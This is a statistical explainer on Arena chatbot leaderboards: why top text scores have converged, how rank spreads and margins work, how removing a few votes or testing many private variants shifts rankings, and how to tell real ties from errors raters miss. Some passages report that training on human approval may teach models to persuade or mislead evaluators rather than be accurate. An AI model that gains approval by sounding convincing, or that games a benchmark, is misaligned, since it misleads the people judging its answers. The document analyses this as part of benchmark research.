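| October 2026 | Google 1525 | Anthropic 1507 | Meta 1494 | 1488 to 1494 | 31 to 37 |

(The October table doesn't print places 11 to 15. The fourth developer is either in one of those places or is Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 was sixteenth with 1488.)

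Between March and October, the gap between the best four developers grew, but the gap between the top models shrank. The leader moved ahead while the models behind it moved closer together. Meta's best model scored 1335 in March, 168 points behind the leader. By October, its Muse Spark 1.3 was ninth, 31 points behind. At least eight developers had a model within 48 points of first place that month.

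The drop from 97 to 22 points is less certain than it looks, because the later edition of Stanford HAI's report used style-controlled scores and the earlier one apparently did not. For February 2025, DeepSeek's best model has 1362 points in one edition, 23 behind the leading American model, and 1400 in the next, 5 behind. Within the 2026 edition, the March leader has 1503 points in one chart and about 1510 in another, a difference almost as large as the 8 points between Anthropic and xAI.

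The best model with downloadable weights was 174 points behind the best closed model in May 2023 and 7 points behind in August 2024, but the gap had widened again to 49 points by March 2026.

### How to read one row

The top ten rows of the October text board are below, with each interval given as two endpoints. Labels such as "high" and "max" show how much reasoning the model is set to do before it answers.

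| Raw rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1525 | 1516–1534 | 4,892 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1507 | 1499–1515 | 6,272 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1504 | 1501–1507 | 79,415 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1504 | 1500–1508 | 40,026 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1501 | 1497–1505 | 65,192 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1501 | 1495–1507 | 13,063 |
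| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | 1495–1501 | 84,095 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1497 | 1492–1502 | 31,437 |
| 9 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 1494 | 1488–1500 | 14,694 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 | 1490–1498 | 66,315 |

The raw rank is the position of the score, and every model gets a different one. The 2024 table in Tom's Guide shows the older system, in which the three leading models all had rank 1. Ties now appear in the rank spread, whose two ends Arena defines for a model M as

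best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower endpoint is above M's upper endpoint

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above M's lower endpoint

For Claude Opus 5.5, in second place, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Its upper endpoint is 1515. Only Gemini 4 Argon has a lower endpoint above that (1516), so the best rank is 1 + 1, or 2.
2. Its lower endpoint is 1499. Eight other models in the table have an upper endpoint above that. Only the tenth, at 1498, does not.
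3. The worst rank is therefore 1 + 8, or 9. It would be lower still if a model in places 11 to 15 had an interval that reached above 1499.

The second-place model has a rank spread of 2 to 9, so it could rank as low as ninth. Gemini 4 Argon's rank spread is 1 because no other model's interval reaches 1516, the bottom of its own. The gap between its interval and Claude Opus 5.5's is one point, which could be due to rounding alone.

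The gap between strong models has shrunk much more than the precision of their scores has improved. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo led Claude 2.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, by 99 points on the LMSYS leaderboard, with 7,007 and 5,929 votes respectively. The first and second models in October 2026 had similar numbers of votes, so the margin of error for the difference was about 12 points on both dates. The lead was eight times that margin in 2023 and one and a half times in 2026.

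Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can mislead someone comparing two particular models. Claude Opus 4.6 (high) has a spread of 2 to 7, and the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.7 has a best rank of 5, so they count as tied. But their score intervals, 1501–1507 and 1490–1498, don't overlap, and the 10-point gap is twice its margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 could be seventh, and Claude Opus 4.7 could be fifth, but these figures make it very unlikely that both are true.

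Two scores can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 overlap between 1499 and 1500, but the gap of 13 points is larger than its margin of 10, so it would be significant in a test of that pair alone. The spread is a reasonable guide to a model's place in the field, but the gap and its margin are better for choosing between two models.

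Small score differences can also produce large changes in raw rank. In the table that IT之家 (2026) printed a week earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 had climbed from twelfth to fifth on the coding board. Its score of 1550 had a margin of error of 16 points, while the models from second to eleventh place were within 12 points of each other. Even the first-place model had a rank spread of 1 to at least 11.

Unchanged scores can also be misleading. IT之家 described the top of the text board as stable from one week to the next, but both articles list identical scores and vote counts for all ten models. The second table reprinted the same data, so it doesn't confirm the first.

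### The same week on other boards

Arena runs separate leaderboards for different tasks, and the top models are closer on some than on others. Scores from different boards can't be compared, but the gaps between scores can, because each gap implies a win rate among that board's voters.

| Board, October 2026 | First | Tenth | Gap | Expected win rate of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1562 | 1540 | 22 | 53% |
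| Text | 1525 | 1494 | 31 | 54% |
| Video generation | 1516 | 1427 | 89 | 63% |
| Web development | 1813 | 1674 | 139 | 69% |
| Image generation | 1425 | 1269 | 156 | 71% |

The web-development board, where models build websites and apps, is the most useful comparison with the text board because many of the same language models appear on both. Scores on web development are further apart, both at the top and lower down. First and twenty-seventh place were 210 points apart on web development and 47 points apart on text. GPT-6 Astra, second on web development, had a rank spread of 2 to 3 with 5,189 votes, while Claude Opus 5.5, second on text, had a spread of 2 to 9 despite having more votes.

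The models' order also differs between boards. Gemini 4 Argon led the text board but was ninth on web development, 135 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra, which had joined the text board in September, was outside its top ten.

Different settings of one model are also much further apart on web development than on text. On text, the "high" versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 led the ordinary versions by 6 and 7 points. On web development, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its "xhigh" setting led the same model at "high" by 59 points. Someone who looked only at the text board might conclude that extra reasoning makes almost no difference.

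Two features of the web board weaken the contrast a little. Its scores have no style control, so visual taste may account for some of the 139 points. Some of its scores are also close together, with the seventh to tenth models spanning only 17 points, compared with 98 for the top six.

### Why the text scores are so close

The simplest explanation is that the models have become more alike in quality. Eight companies with separate models are unlikely to reach similar scores through a quirk of the ranking alone. Some evidence that doesn't depend on votes also supports this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Stanford HAI found the top 15 models just over 4 percentage points apart in early 2026. But the top 15 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly, were about 21 percentage points apart. The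 models seem to be close at answering questions and further apart at building things and operating software.

Extra versions of one developer's models take places from other companies, but they explain very little of the compression in the top scores. In October, Anthropic held seven of the top ten places on the text board, and two of the seven were ordinary versions of models that also appeared at a "high" setting. Without those two, the tenth model would come from places 12 to 16, with a score between 1488 and 1494, and the gap between first and tenth would be 31 to 37 points instead of 31. Anthropic also held five of the top ten places on the web development board, where the gap was 139 points.

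Easy prompts could explain much more. Suppose the leader beats the tenth model 69% of the time on a quarter of prompts, as on web development, and the two do equally well on the rest. The leader's overall win rate is then 0.25 × 69% + 0.75 × 50%, or about 55%. That is a lead of 33 points, close to the real gap on the text board. In November 2025, Arena said it had built its Expert ranking from the most demanding 5.5% of prompts to get "sharper separations between models".

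On the text board, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3 or 4 points below Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 3 points below Fable 5. These differences are within or close to the margins of error, so voters detected no improvement in the newer models. In web development, however, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 122 points above Claude Opus 5. Either ordinary chat prompts don't reveal the improvements, or the developer improved skills that ordinary chat doesn't use.

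The coding board doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument. Its prompts appear to be the coding questions from the text board, with about a quarter as many votes per model. Coding is usually among the harder uses of a chatbot, yet the first and tenth models were only 22 points apart, closer than on the text board as a whole. The gap may depend on whether voters can see the difference between two answers. A visitor can open two finished web pages and notice that a button doesn't work, but may not run two pieces of code shown in a chat window.

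Counting ties as half-wins also pulls scores together, but ties alone can't explain how much the gap has narrowed since 2023. If 35% of votes were ties in late 2023, a 130-point gap meant that the leader won about 78% of decisive votes. With that same win rate, the gap would shrink to 31 points only if about 84% of votes were ties. No published tie rate for Arena is close to that.

That leaves changes in the scoring and in the voters. In July 2025, Arena began to give less weight to votes on frequently compared pairs. It noted that this widened the confidence intervals and would put more models in tied ranks. The number of ties on the leaderboard would therefore rise after that month even if the models had stayed the same, but wider intervals don't bring the scores themselves closer together.

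Most of the other changes should have pushed the scores apart:

- In July 2025 Arena limited repeats of the most common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. If many of those prompts were greetings and other easy requests, the remaining votes separate models better.
- In September 2025 it began to remove voters whose choices looked arbitrary. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%.
- In May 2026 it began to count votes from converted direct chats, which include no ties and come from longer and harder prompts.

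The top scores drew closer anyway, so these changes are unlikely to be the cause. The effect of the switch to style control is harder to judge, because it can widen or narrow a gap.

Chen and colleagues studied pairs of unchanged models and found no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes in 2024. That share should have fallen towards one half if the public had been losing its ability to tell models apart. But the study ends in August 2024, before most of the growth in Arena's audience, and a different mix of visitors since then could have had an effect that nobody has measured.

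The evidence suggests that the top scores are close because developers have caught up with one another and because everyday prompts don't bring out much of the difference that remains. The 139-point gap on web development is hard to explain if the models are equally good at everything.

### Top scores are still rising

The top scores have stayed close together while rising. Stanford HAI gives the best model 1322 points in 2023 and 1503 in March 2026. If the scale stayed fixed, the newer model should beat the older one about 74% of the time. The scale barely moved between March and October, when the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the March leader, still had 1504 and 1498 points. By then, Gemini 4 Argon had passed them with 1525. Voters can still tell a new leader from an old one, but each new leader's rivals improve quickly enough to stay close behind.

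The rise seems to have slowed. On style-controlled scores, the top score rose 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026, or about 90 a year, and 22 points in the following seven months, or about 38 a year. The later rate depends on a single release, so a strong model in November could change it considerably.

Higher scores may also not mean better answers, because voters often don't check facts and a model can gain votes by sounding convincing. One version of this argument uses a straight line fitted to earlier models, on which top scores rise by about 159 points a year. Leading models in 2025 scored above the line. GPT-5 scored 1442 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 1406 on the line, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1455, compared with 1384. DeepSeek-R1 was also above the line, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of whether a model reinforces users' delusions. On this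 argument, training on human approval may have taught the models to persuade.

The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on a few models and three other explanations fit equally well: models had begun to reason at length before answering, Arena had changed its methods, or the line was wrong from the start. The line has also failed since, giving about 1590 for a model released at the end of September 2026, some 65 points more than Gemini 4 Argon's score. If growing persuasiveness had been raising scores above the trend, the effect had either stopped by then or become too small to see.

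Persuasion could still partly explain the small gaps. Stanford HAI cites research in which extra training on Arena-style data improved a model's results on tests derived from Arena, and suggests that a model's standing may partly reflect adaptation to the site. If every developer trains on similar votes, their models will learn the same tastes. The models' scores would then rise relative to older models and converge, whether or not their answers became more accurate. Votes alone can't distinguish this from real improvement, so researchers would also need to check the facts in the winning and losing answers.

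## Checking whether a small lead is real

On Arena's October 2026 text board, the models in second to fifth place were within 6 points of each other. The first check is whether a gap is larger than its margin of error, and gaps this small usually aren't. A gap that passes can still mislead, because the margin covers only chance variation in one set of votes. It doesn't account for a developer picking the best of many test versions, or for changes in who votes.

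### How few votes hold up the lead

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing as few as two votes from a public release of 57,477 Arena votes could change the top-ranked model. Removing three changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed the top ten.

| Dataset | Results to remove | Share of the total |
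|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, automatic judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut:

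1. Fit scores to all the votes.
2. Take the two closest models on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing. A formula gives this without a new fit for every vote.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a preset share of the total.
5. Fit the scores again. If the order hasn't changed, move on to the next closest pair.

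This method takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Any reversal it finds is real, because step 5 refits the model in full. It can miss reversals, though, since some votes affect the result only when they are removed together.

In a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote changes the scores more when its result is less expected. For a model with 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a loss to an equal lowers its score by about 0.12 points, and a loss to a model it should beat 90% of the time lowers it by about 0.2. Removing two such upsets raises the score by about 0.4 points, enough to change the leader only if the top two models have almost equal scores.

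Two further tests by Huang and colleagues confirm that the top two models were nearly tied. When the researchers left out every vote involving the second-placed model, the number of deleted votes needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Leaving out the second to fifth models raised it to 63. In 100 separate trials, they also deleted a random 1% of the votes, and the leader stayed first in only 77. Deleting a random 1% typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the original lead must have been smaller than that. In every other dataset in the table, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

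Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. Expert raters can't be the whole explanation, since the version with an automatic judge also took far more removals than Arena to change the top ranking. MT-Bench also had only six models, which made a near-tie at the top less likely. The basketball results, which don't depend on anyone's taste, were fragile too.

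Letting models with overlapping confidence intervals share a place helps only a little. In the Arena data, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness, because a tiny change in the votes can add or remove a model whose interval barely touches the leader's.

A lead can be real even if removing a small share of the votes would reverse it. Suppose A beats B in 51% of decisive votes, a lead of about 7 Elo points. Removing just over 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, reverses the order whether there are 1,000 votes or a million. With 1,000 votes, the lead is well within its margin of error. With a million, it is 20 standard errors from zero, so A really is ahead among those voters and prompts. The share of votes that must be removed mainly measures how small the lead is, so a confidence interval is still needed to judge whether the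 lead could be due to chance.

The removal check is still useful because voters are not a random sample of the people a company wants to serve. If removing 2% of votes would reverse the order, a slightly different mix of users or prompts could too. With only two models, the check needs no software, since the number of votes for A that must be removed to put B ahead is A's wins minus B's wins, plus one.

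It also shows which votes to read. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 Turbo originally led, but both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, so removing them must have lifted it past GPT-4-1106-preview. One voter asked how to package Python classes and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. The other asked for C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred a list from StripedHyena, also much weaker, that was mostly about general AI applications. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it rated GPT-4-0125-preview's answer clearly better both times.

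A published ranking should leave out a vote only under a rule that applies to every vote, such as a minimum reading time. A model that wins 90% of the time against a weak opponent should lose one vote in ten, so removing its upset losses would inflate its score.

### The best of many test versions

Developers often have several candidate versions of a model before releasing one. Suppose a developer tests 50 identical copies under different codenames, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes only the highest score.

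1. The standard error of each copy's win share is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points.
2. At 6.95 Elo points per percentage point, the standard error of each score is about 6.3 points.
3. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean.
4. The published score is therefore about 14 points too high on average.

If 30% of the votes are ties and count as half-wins, the standard error falls to 5.3 points and the excess to about 12.

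| Identical copies tested | Excess, 1,000 votes each | Excess, 3,000 votes each | Excess, 3,000 votes each, 30% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 12 points |

An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for testing many copies of the same model. With 50 copies, there is a 72% chance that at least one has a 95% interval entirely above its true score.

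*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this problem to public attention in April 2025. Most of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including Arena's image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. The private models' scores are not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

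The paper proves that the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than a typical one. Only the size of this effect is disputed. In the paper's simulation, a developer's models had an average score of 1200, and testing more of them raised the best score. It reports gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both come from the same settings.

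Arena objected in its reply that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that their result was not evidence about Arena itself. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive. The 11 points are close to the 12 calculated above for identical copies at a 30% tie rate.

The estimates differ mainly because the simulated models differ in strength. Picking the best of them brings a real improvement as well as some luck, while the 11 points appear to be luck alone. For example, if 20 variants have true strengths with a standard deviation of 26 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the best score will be about 50 points above the average, and about 47 of those points will be real. Luck contributes most when the variants are equally good, because nothing else separates them.

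The researchers also tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point difference is well within the gap's margin of error of about 30. But a developer who could publish either score would choose 1069 and gain four places without improving the model. The test shows that luck can change a model's rank when scores are close, as both sides' figures imply, but a single pair gives little information about the average size of the effect.

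The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so at least part of it is probably real.

Three disagreements remain:

- **How much private variants differ.** Luck explains most of the gain if they are nearly identical and little of it if they are not. Arena has the scores that would settle this.
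- **Whether a higher Arena score means a better model.** Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The critics reply that a developer may instead find the version that best suits Arena's voters. They trained a small model with different amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with an automatic judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena answers that an automatic judge on a fixed set of prompts doesn't represent its voters.
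- **Whether every developer had the same chance.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies. According to Arena, its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025.

The critics asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap how many variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena instead promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced in September 2025 applies to any model it tested anonymously before a public release. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the changelog doesn't say how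 many that is.

The number of new votes matters if Arena pools them with the old ones. With 3,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after it, 60% of the luck remains, or about 9 of the original 14 points. Reducing it to 1.4 points takes 27,000 new votes. Using only the new votes removes the luck immediately but widens the interval. Arena has scored a model on part of its votes before, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards in July 2026 from votes cast on or after 1 July.

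A private team can avoid the problem by choosing a version with one set of votes and measuring its lead with another. The second set should come from new prompts, because the first prompts, as well as the first voters, may have happened to favor the winning version. If the team can't collect a second set, it can at least subtract the expected excess in the table above from the winner's score.

### Who votes, and how often each model appears

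Similar luck affects the top of any crowded leaderboard. When many models are nearly equal, first place tends to go to one whose score is too high, and models with few votes have the largest errors. In October 2026, the first and second models on Arena's text board had the fewest votes in the top ten, so their scores were the least certain of the ten. This isn't evidence that they were lucky, because they were also among the newest and had less time to collect votes.

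Some models collect votes much faster than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the busiest models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while those from Reka, a smaller company, never exceeded 3.3%. Each figure is the highest that any of a company's models reached on any day, in samples of about 150 battles a day, so luck inflates it, though not enough to explain a tenfold difference. If a model's true rate were 20%, its highest rate over 40 such days would average about 27%.

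Sampling a model more often doesn't by itself raise its score, but it narrows the confidence interval. With ten times as many votes, the interval is about a third as wide, so a leaderboard can show a small lead as clear for one company's model and uncertain for another's. The developer of the model sampled more often also receives more of the prompts that visitors write, which it may use to prepare its next model.

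The mix of voters also changes over time. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model strong in Russian could gain a few points from this without any change in its answers. The problem is worse when one of the two models no longer receives votes, which was true of 205 of the 243 public models in the critics' data. In the critics' simulation, four models competed while the mix of tasks changed, and retiring one halfway through produced a different final order. A small lead over a retired model is therefore weak evidence unless both models collected most of their votes in the same period.

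Some voters choose arbitrarily. If one vote in ten is random, a true 20-point lead shrinks to about 18 points. This rarely changes the order of two models that are far apart, but it can when many models have similar scores. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Deliberate manipulation needs fewer votes. Another study they cite found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings.

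In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", which it describes as arbitrary and unrelated to the quality of the answers. The effect depends on how Arena identifies those users. Removing people who always pick the left-hand answer is safe, but removing people who often disagree with the majority would favor the models that the majority already likes. The changelog doesn't describe the test, so outsiders can't tell how it affects any particular lead.

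Later changes to the filtering rules can also move scores without new votes. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, both those for data quality and those for answers that reveal a model's identity. It said rankings changed very little but that models with fewer votes might see larger shifts. An analyst running a private comparison should choose the filters before seeing the results, then report the lead with and without them.

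### What a report of a small lead should disclose

- The number of wins, losses and ties between the two models, and the interval for the gap.
- The number of versions the developer tested, including different system prompts and reasoning settings, and the score of each.
- Which votes came before the choice of version and which came after, with the lead on the later votes alone.
- The smallest number of removed votes that reverses the order.
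- The number of voters, the largest share of votes from one person, and the languages and dates of the prompts.
- The filters on votes and voters, and the lead without them.
- Whether the scores control for style.
- Any commercial link between the people who ran the comparison and the developers.

A report can cover most of these checks in a short paragraph, such as: "We tested six versions of A on 3,000 votes each and chose the best. On 10,000 new votes, A won 3,650, B won 3,350 and 3,000 were ties. Counting ties as half-wins, A leads by 10 Elo points (95% interval 5 to 16), and removing 301 of A's wins would put B ahead."

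## Telling equal quality from differences that raters miss

If those 10,000 new votes had split evenly, the team would know that neither model led among its raters, and it could use an equivalence test to show that any gap was small. But it still wouldn't know why the votes were even.

Votes may split about evenly between two models for three reasons. The answers may be equally good. One answer may be better in a way that raters don't notice, for example because the other contains a wrong date (a missed difference). Or raters may see the difference clearly but be about evenly divided over which answer they prefer (split taste). A single tie vote can have the same three causes, because people click "tie" when both answers seem equally good, when they can't tell which is better, and when each answer is better in its own way.

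A company's next step depends on why the vote was close. If the models are equally good, it can pick the cheaper one. If raters missed a difference, it should find out which model is better before the worse one harms its customers. If raters have different tastes, it could offer both styles as a setting.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes a forced choice and more than one vote on each pair.

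| Test | Equal quality | Missed difference | Split taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | About 50% | About 50% if raters guess | About 50% if the camps are equal |
| Same rater at a later date | About 50% | About 50% if raters guess | Close to 100% |
| Experts with time and tools | No consistent favorite | Mostly pick the same answer | Disagree, for reasons of taste |
| Outside check of correctness | Both do equally well | One answer does better | Neither has a consistent advantage |

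Suppose every rater in a large group tosses a coin on each pair. Two raters agree half the time, and each rater repeats their own earlier verdict half the time. In a second group, half the raters always choose the shorter answer and half always choose the longer one. Two raters picked at random share a preference half the time, so agreement is again 50%, but each rater always repeats their own verdict. If raters in the second group vote against their preference by mistake 5% of the time, they still repeat themselves 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and agreement between raters stays at 50%.

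Repeat votes show when raters' tastes differ, but they can't separate equal quality from a difference that raters miss, because someone who doesn't notice that a date is wrong votes as randomly as someone comparing two equally good answers.

Observed repeat rates usually fall between 50%, which random choice would produce, and 100%. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same answer again 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, that rate could come from people who follow a mild preference 80% of the time, or from people who have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

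Raters who miss an error may base their vote on something else instead of guessing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round evaluation of several language models, the evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors. A person who always votes for the longer answer will vote the same way each time they see the same pair. A missed difference can then look like a difference in taste between raters or, if most raters share the habit, like a clear win for the worse answer. Only the last two rows of the table can reveal this problem.

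*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes these distinctions more formally. It divides a rater's label into the reading that people share, the rater's stable departure from it, the item's difficulty for everyone, the rater's general habits (such as strictness), and noise that varies between occasions.

Unclear instructions can also make raters appear to have different tastes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists task wording and interface design among the sources of disagreement, alongside the data and the annotators. If half the raters think "better" means more accurate and half think it means more pleasant to read, they will form two groups that consistently disagree until the instruction is made clearer.

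### Planting errors of known size

The most direct way to learn what raters miss is to make one answer worse on purpose. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 factual questions, such as one about what inspired the architecture of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers of roughly five or eight sentences to each question. The researchers put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer without changing its style, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. Three non-expert annotators then compared all the pairs.

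The annotators called a tie 18% of the time and picked the more accurate answer in 76.83% of their other votes. Out of every 100 votes, 63 were right, 19 were wrong and 18 were ties. If raters who spot an error always vote against it, and the rest guess at random or call a tie, the 19 wrong guesses imply about 19 lucky ones. That would leave only about 44 votes out of 100 in which raters noticed the error.

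Errors like these are easy to miss in an ordinary comparison. Counting ties as half-wins, the more accurate answer scored 72%. Suppose model B makes such an error on one prompt in ten where model A doesn't, and the two are otherwise equal. If raters caught every error, A would score 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points. At the measured 72%, A scores only 52.2% overall, a lead of 15 points, which takes about five times as many votes to detect.

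The 76.83% figure has a margin of error of at least 5 points because it comes from only 100 pairs and three people. The "accurate" answers may also contain mistakes that the researchers overlooked. Errors inserted by hand may be easier to spot than a model's own, which tend to fit the sentences around them.

How visible an error is also depends on the reader. In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification with three planted problems, without knowing they were planted. All three found the ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out. The programmer also flagged the security hole and came near the logical contradiction, while the psychologists did neither. Three people are too few to estimate detection rates, but a team could run the same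 test on its own raters, planting both minor and serious errors and recording who catches which.

### Pairs with an answer that can be checked

When prompts have known answers, the analyst can compare votes with an answer key that raters haven't seen, without planting errors. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators who could see the relevant background compared the final answers from two versions of an assistant. They marked 39 of 96 comparisons as equally good. In the other 57, their choice matched a correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% interval 59% to 82%).

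A language model produced that score, so some of the 16 mismatches may be its mistakes rather than the raters'. The scores on the 39 ties would be just as useful. If the tied answers also had equal scores, the raters were probably right to call them equal. If the scores differed, the raters either missed the difference or didn't think it mattered.

Running code is a stronger check. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to 310 hard programming problems with GPT-4 solutions that had failed the tests. Automatic judges that couldn't run the code chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. A judge based on GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71% when it could run the code. The researchers suspect that the judges favored text resembling their own. No people judged these pairs, but the result shows how a judge can be consistently wrong when it needs a tool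 to detect the difference.

Human raters make many mistakes even when judging one answer at a time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators misjudged whether an answer was correct in 31% to 58.5% of cases, depending on the task and on whether the model had been trained on human approval.

An answer key also needs checking. Findeis and colleagues compared their 116 hard math problems with publicly reported errors in the source dataset and found two wrong answers in the key. They then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no more errors. Prompts with an answer key may also differ from the prompts a company cares about, since two models can do equally well on math but differ in how well they explain a diagnosis.

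### Ties that raters agree on

People can agree on ties as reliably as on winners if they know what counts as a tie. For example, in the June 2026 audit from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, three computer science graduate students compared 100 pairs of step-by-step solutions and chose between "A is better", "B is better", "both are equally good" and "both are equally bad". Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71.

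The annotators saw the correct answer to each problem. They were instructed to mark a pair equally good if both solutions reached that answer without a clear logical flaw, and equally bad if both failed, stopped early or contained serious reasoning errors. They used the two tie options on 41% to 53% of pairs, far more often than raters do in most comparisons of chat answers. If they had chosen ties whenever they were undecided, different annotators would have tied different pairs, and kappa would have been much lower.

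The annotators also hardly ever confused the two kinds of tie. Merging "equally good" and "equally bad" into one option raises agreement from 77% to 78% for one pair of annotators and leaves it unchanged for the other two pairs (83% and 75%). This means that in 300 comparisons between two people's verdicts, there was only one case where one person called both solutions good and the other called both bad.

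Several features of the audit made agreement easier. The researchers chose the pairs so that both solutions were correct in 30% of them and both were wrong in 25%. The solutions came from small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and some stopped before reaching an answer. Most importantly, the annotators didn't have to find the right answer themselves. The kappa of 0.71 shows that a clear criterion can produce reliable ties, but people might not agree as well about two polished letters to a landlord.

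The instructions in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) are stricter about style. Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics saw the reference answer and put correctness first. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied. But one of the four options, "both bad / cannot judge", combines pairs in which both answers are wrong with pairs that the annotator can't judge reliably. A separate "can't tell" option would be more useful, because an honest rater would choose it when there might be a difference they can't detect.

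### Experts with time and tools

Many prompts have no answer key, so the best available check is an expert who can look things up. Ordinary raters both miss errors and report errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in texts generated from data. The researchers, who had expertise in that task, reviewed 108 of the marks and judged only 45.3% of them correct. They also reviewed errors marked by language models, and the ones they confirmed overlapped with the crowdworkers' marks by only 24% on a strict count and 51% on a looser one, so the crowdworkers probably missed many real errors.

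That review was small, and its reviewers had designed the study. A more careful version would have an expert vote without knowing which model wrote which answer and write down the reason for each vote, which a second expert would then check. If the reason is a factual claim, such as "The dose in answer B is twice the recommended maximum," and the second expert confirms it, the ordinary raters missed a difference. A reason such as "Answer B is too chatty" is a matter of taste, even when an expert gives it.

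*VariErr NLI* (2024) used a similar method on a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and gave 1,933 explanations, then judged whether their own and each other's explanations held up. Of 153 "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only when the other annotators' judgments were combined. Asking raters to recheck their own votes is therefore a weak test for errors, though it works well for finding stable preferences.

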